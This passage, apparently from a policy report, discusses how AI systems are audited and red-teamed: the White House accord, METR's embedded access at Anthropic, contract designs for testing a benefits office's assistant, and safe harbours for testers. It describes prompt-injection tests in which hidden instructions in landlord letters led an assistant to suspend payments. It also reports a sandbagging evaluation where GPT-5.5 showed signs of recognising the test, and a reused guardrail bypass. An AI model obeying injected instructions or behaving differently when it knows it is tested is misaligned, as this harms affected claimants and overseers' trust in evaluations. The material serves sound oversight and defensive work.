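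The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord, which calls for auditors to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its filters to block 90% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and they do. The auditor can confirm this without considering whether 90% is enough. To give an opinion on whether the guardrails are adequate, the auditor would also have to judge the 90% target. The board committee must see that the company fixes any problems the auditors find, but the accord doesn't call for anyone to judge whether a model should be released.

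The companies were still putting the accord into practice in early December. After meeting the administration's AI task force, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump had already ordered a scheme in June for the government to examine frontier models before release, but that is voluntary too, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

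### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let external evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic started in October with METR, the non-profit that had compared developers' safety policies. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI had not yet carried out its plan when UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* summarised the arrangements that month.

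METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how the models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

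Such access would have helped with Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the repaired model. An evaluator inside the company could see the final version, ask what had changed and read the staff's doubts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the arrangement is meant to close the gap between what evaluators know and what the company knows. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

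Security practitioners disagree about how much six evaluators can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some areas unexamined. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure.

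The comparison with banks also fails because METR can't stop a release. A bank inspector reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR reports to the public and to Anthropic. If METR published an opinion that a model's guardrails are inadequate, or that a release is unjustified, Anthropic could still release the model the next day. Anthropic might lose customers over the criticism, or a director might intervene, so METR has more influence than a tester with a confidentiality agreement.

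### Deployments that nobody has to question

In many deployments, none of these arrangements requires anyone to ask whether the system should be used. Suppose the benefits office is in a country without an equivalent of Article 27, and its supplier builds the assistant on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer checks whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, the supplier makes sure the assistant meets the contract, and the security firm looks for ways to attack it. All three can do their jobs well without asking whether software should suspend payments. The head of the office can ask, but she doesn't have to unless local law requires it. NIST's framework doesn't bind her either. *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018) states that its use is voluntary for organisations outside the US federal government.

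Private companies often have even fewer obligations. A shop that lets an agent answer customers' emails, or a firm that gives its staff an AI browser, may have to comply with privacy and consumer law but usually doesn't have to show that the deployment is worth its risks. Developers of less powerful models may also fall outside the laws on frontier AI, and a developer that has signed neither the EU's code nor the White House Accord hasn't made the commitments in either. Having so few obligations is reasonable for a chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours, but harder to defend for a system that decides who gets a flat or a job in places where no specific law covers such decisions.

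An organisation may also give a system new permissions after someone has approved it. Under NIST's framework, certain events can trigger a new review of an authorisation. A city without such a rule could change a single setting to let an assistant that only flags documents start suspending payments, and the security firm might not hear about it until the next annual test.

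## How could a test engagement include the question of deployment?

If no law requires anyone to ask whether software should suspend payments, the city council can write that question into the security firm's contract. The firm's role could range from giving a warning if its testers notice something alarming to vetoing deployment.

### Five arrangements

The cheapest arrangement is a flaw report with a duty to escalate. The firm runs an ordinary penetration test, but must also tell someone senior about any serious concern, even one outside the scope. Testers can notice that the assistant has rejected genuine payslips without knowing benefits law, but they will report only what they happen to see.

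The council could also ask for an opinion on whether the guardrails are adequate. It would have to set the limit before the test, because otherwise the office could choose one that the results already meet. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise want auditors of leading AI companies to apply criteria fixed in advance. The firm would then judge the guardrails but not whether to deploy the system, so the main danger is that people read a good result as approval of the whole plan.

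A separate deployment review would add the knowledge that the testers lack. After the test, one of the testers would join a panel with a caseworker, a benefits lawyer, a statistician and a claimant. The tester would explain how far an attack could spread, and the panel would weigh that against the other considerations. This costs much more than a test, and if the panel meets after the office has signed the supplier's contract, it may be too late to change anything.

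Under the fourth arrangement, the firm recommends for or against deployment, and the head of the office must answer in writing. OpenAI has done something similar with technical advice. It asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst misuse of its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. That advice was about methods, but a deployment owner could answer advice about release in the same way. If the arrangement fails, it will probably be because the office replies only that it has "noted" the advice.

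A veto would require the firm to know as much as the panel and to answer to the public for its decision. It might also deter good testers. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who usually have far less money than developers, may turn down the riskiest systems because they fear lawsuits. A firm that blocked a supplier's sale would have even more reason to fear one. The council could limit the veto to enforcing a rule the council had set, such as no launch while more than two forgeries a month get through. The firm's measurement could then stop the launch, but only on grounds the council had chosen.

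| Arrangement | What the testers must know | Independence | Extra cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw report with a duty to escalate | How to attack the system and recognise signs of harm | Needs a route past the project manager | A few hours | Testers never see the harm |
| Opinion on guardrail adequacy | The threat model and the limit | The client must not change the limit afterwards | More tests and better statistics | Readers take it for approval |
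| Deployment review with a tester on the panel | Security, while others supply the rest | Depends on who picks the panel | Several specialists' time | The panel meets too late |
| Recommendation that requires a written answer | Enough about benefits, errors and alternatives to give advice | Needs protection from loss of work | Wider research and a reply | Mild advice or an empty reply |
| Veto | Everything the decision depends on | Needs public authority as well as freedom from the client | Delay and legal risk | Testers block too much, or never dare to block |

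### What financial auditors write

Financial auditors have long used standard wording to tell clients unwelcome things. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from the Irish body that supervises auditors, sets out when they must depart from a clean opinion, which the standard calls "unmodified". Auditors first ask whether they have found an error or merely lack evidence. They then ask whether its effects are material, meaning large enough to matter to readers, and whether they are also pervasive, for example because they reach well beyond one part of the accounts. The last column applies the same distinctions to the benefits office.

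| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | Equivalent at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material error | The guardrails meet all the council's limits |
| Qualified | An error, or a gap in the evidence, is material but not pervasive | The guardrails stop forgeries, but a hidden instruction could cut off up to 40 households |
| Adverse | Errors are material and pervasive | One email could stop all 40,000 payments |
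| Disclaimer of opinion | Evidence is missing, and the possible effects are material and pervasive | The supplier won't let the firm test hidden instructions at all |

An AI tester could word a disclaimer as "unable to conclude". This would be useful because a client who pays for a test expects a result, and a tester who found nothing may feel pressure to call the system safe.

IAASA also tells auditors what to do when managers restrict their work. They first ask the managers to lift the restriction. If the managers refuse, the auditors tell the people who oversee the organisation and look for the evidence elsewhere. If they can't find it and its absence could have pervasive effects, they withdraw where possible and otherwise disclaim an opinion, which means stating that they can't give one. The security firm could follow the same steps if the supplier refused access to the live version of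 the assistant. It would ask the supplier to reconsider, inform the council, and try to test a copy. If no copy was available, it would report that it could not reach a conclusion and explain why.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite the international version of IAASA's standard. But under IAASA's standard, auditors who lack evidence give a qualified opinion, withdraw or disclaim an opinion, and they give an adverse opinion only for errors they have found. This is fairer to a supplier that may be protecting a trade secret rather than hiding a flaw. The head of the office should still not treat missing evidence as a sign that the system is secure, and she can refuse to launch it until the testing firm gets access.

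A disclaimer can also be right when testers have full access but can't trust the result. Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release, and the model answered correctly. However, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in 52% of the samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test. A tester could describe the good behaviour and say that it is unclear whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

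In that playbook, OpenAI asks testers of guardrails to state which attacker they had in mind, which configuration they tested, how they attacked it, and how much effort they allowed. AISI's experts, for example, built a custom program that reused one bypass of GPT-5.5's guardrails at every step of a long task. If they had tried only simple prompts, their results would have supported a much narrower claim.

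A testing firm that wants to offend nobody could write "unable to conclude" every time. IAASA makes this harder for auditors by requiring them to explain why they couldn't get the evidence and to describe any other problems they know about. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Under a similar rule, the testing firm could report that none of its 300 forgeries got through, but it shouldn't add that the checks on forgeries are adequate, because the supplier could quote that sentence alone.

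The comparison with auditing works best for guardrails. An auditor checks accounts against rules someone else wrote, much as a tester would check guardrails against the council's limit, and doesn't say whether the company should be in business. No similar rules exist for whether a deployment is justified. But the firm could also report "unable to conclude" on that question, for instance because nobody has measured how often caseworkers wrongly suspend payments.

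### Who pays, sets the scope and publishes

Testers will write an adverse opinion only if they can afford to lose the client. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider it necessary but insufficient to separate payment from results, because an assessor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their firm's yearly fees. Testers of frontier models would find it hard to stay below that limit because they have few possible clients.

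An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments, starting with money raised through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testers would then depend less on any one developer for money, but would still depend on the industry. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal processes but not replace them. A simpler solution for the benefits office is for the council to choose and pay the testing firm.

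Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they discover something important, because a narrow scope can let a company technically keep its promises without fulfilling their purpose. But the client needs to know what the test will cost, so the office could set most of the scope and leave the firm five days to use as it likes. The firm should also list anything the office or the supplier excluded and give the reason.

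OpenAI's terms are most restrictive about publication. Its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. In the contract excerpts it has released, even the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement count as confidential. OpenAI says it checks for accuracy and confidential information, and METR and Apollo have published reports after such a review. But a company with this power could also block a report, and readers wouldn't know that it existed. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, recommends as much transparency as possible by default.

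Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company's board gets the full report and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. At the benefits office, the council could get the full report, and the public summary could leave out the wording of any attack that still works.

### Protection for testers

Testers who work without a contract can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven developers and drew on their own research experience. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three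 of the seven. They acknowledge that their sample is imperfect, partly because it leaves out people whom the risks had deterred from such research.

They propose two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer also tries not to penalise testers' accounts and gives testers a fair appeal if it does.

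The most important condition is that the developer must not be the sole judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta both reserved the right to decide this alone. A company's promise also can't protect testers from criminal charges or from lawsuits by others.

Protection has improved since then, but unevenly. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other organisations can adopt. According to CyberScoop, this safe harbour covers research on AI safety as well as security. Under its general safe harbour, HackerOne tells the two sides to settle disputes about good faith according to common practice in security research. In March, OpenAI (2026) began accepting reports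 of abuse and safety risks that aren't security vulnerabilities. US law has changed less. The Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for AI research, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says such research still lacks a clear legal safe harbour.

This could affect even a firm under contract. The head of the benefits office can authorise an attack on her office's AI assistant, but the model inside it may belong to a developer whose terms forbid jailbreaks, so the firm should get the developer's permission too. A safe harbour also won't help a firm that loses its next contract because it criticised a deployment, so the contract should forbid the office to withhold payment over the firm's conclusions.

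Testers also need somewhere to report a flaw that affects other people's systems. In ordinary security work, testers tell the maker first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar procedure for AI models, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest centres that would pass reports to everyone affected.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems in *FLARE-AI*. Only three accepted anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. After consulting 49 experts, including staff at both companies, the team built a form that lets someone send one report to several developers and public registers.

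The form accepts flaws and hazards of any kind, so the security firm could use it to report the hidden instructions and probably the mistaken suspensions. It would be a poor fit for the objection that software should never stop someone's income, because that objection concerns the city's choice rather than a flaw that a developer could repair.

### Red teams open to the public

Most of these protections are for specialists, but members of the public can test systems too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024. Several of the paper's writers work for the non-profit, so they are describing their own organisation's method.

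The first exercise was open online to any adult living in the US, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television assistant reveal spoilers. The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for the second exercise, at a security conference, where two teams attacked office software from four companies. In the third exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, participants looked for cultural and linguistic bias in nine countries and languages.

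At the conference, the organisers also asked the teams whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful for red teaming, so the testers were judging the standard as well as the product. But none of the three exercises included the question of whether anyone should deploy the systems. The companies at the conference had applied to take part, so a company whose product the public might reject could stay away. Kennedy and colleagues give no detailed results, so it is unclear whether the teams' opinions changed anything.

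The benefits office could adapt this by inviting 30 claimants to try to trick the assistant and then criticise the office's list of possible harms. The office could also ask whether they would accept a machine that stops payments. The claimants might mention a harm that nobody at the firm or the office had considered.

### A draft for the benefits office

Of the two draft contracts below, the first requires a flaw report and includes a duty to escalate, and the second requires a recommendation that must be answered in writing. Under both, the firm sends 50 landlord letters containing hidden instructions, 300 forged documents and 400 honest payslips. The council has set two limits for the second contract: no more than two forgeries a month may succeed, and no outsider may be able to stop someone else's payment.

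| Part | Flaw report with a duty to escalate | Recommendation that requires a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope clause | The firm will look for ways to attack or deceive the assistant. If it sees signs of serious harm from any other cause, it will tell the head of the office within two working days, and the council if she does not reply within ten. | The firm will look for ways to attack or deceive the assistant and judge its guardrails against the council's limits. With a caseworker and a benefits lawyer, it will advise whether the assistant should suspend payments. The head of the office will answer in writing before launch. |
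| Finding | After seven of 50 letters with hidden instructions, the assistant suspended the tenant's payment. A caseworker should approve any suspension that follows a landlord's letter. | After seven of 50 letters with hidden instructions, the assistant suspended the tenant's payment. An attacker could cut off 40 households in two days. No known repair makes the model reliably ignore such instructions. |
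| Adequacy opinion | None. The firm sent 300 forged documents and none got through. It has not judged whether the checks are good enough. | Qualified. The guardrails meet the limit on forgeries if about 40 arrive each month and fraudsters find no better method. They do not meet the limit on outsiders who stop other people's payments. |
| Deployment recommendation | None. In a separate letter, the firm warns that the assistant wrongly suspended two of 400 honest claimants, which would mean about 200 a month. Two errors are too few for a reliable estimate, so the office should run a larger trial before launch. | The assistant should flag documents and leave suspensions to caseworkers. The advisers would reconsider if a trial showed fewer wrong suspensions than caseworkers make, staff could restore payments within a day, and the law allowed automatic suspension. |

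The head of the office learns about the honest payslips under either contract. The first lets her launch the assistant anyway without explaining herself, while the second requires her to explain a refusal. She might write that the assistant will suspend payments for a three-month trial because she expects it to stop 50 more improper payments a month than caseworkers do, and that she accepts the risk to about 200 honest claimants. The council could then ask her why saving £10,000 a month is worth so many missed payments.

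The second contract costs more because the caseworker and the lawyer need time to study the alternatives. It also gives the firm more opportunity to soften its advice than a contract for test results alone.

Either contract should say when the firm's conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. The office could list those changes in advance, starting with a change of setting that lets the assistant suspend payments instead of only flagging documents.
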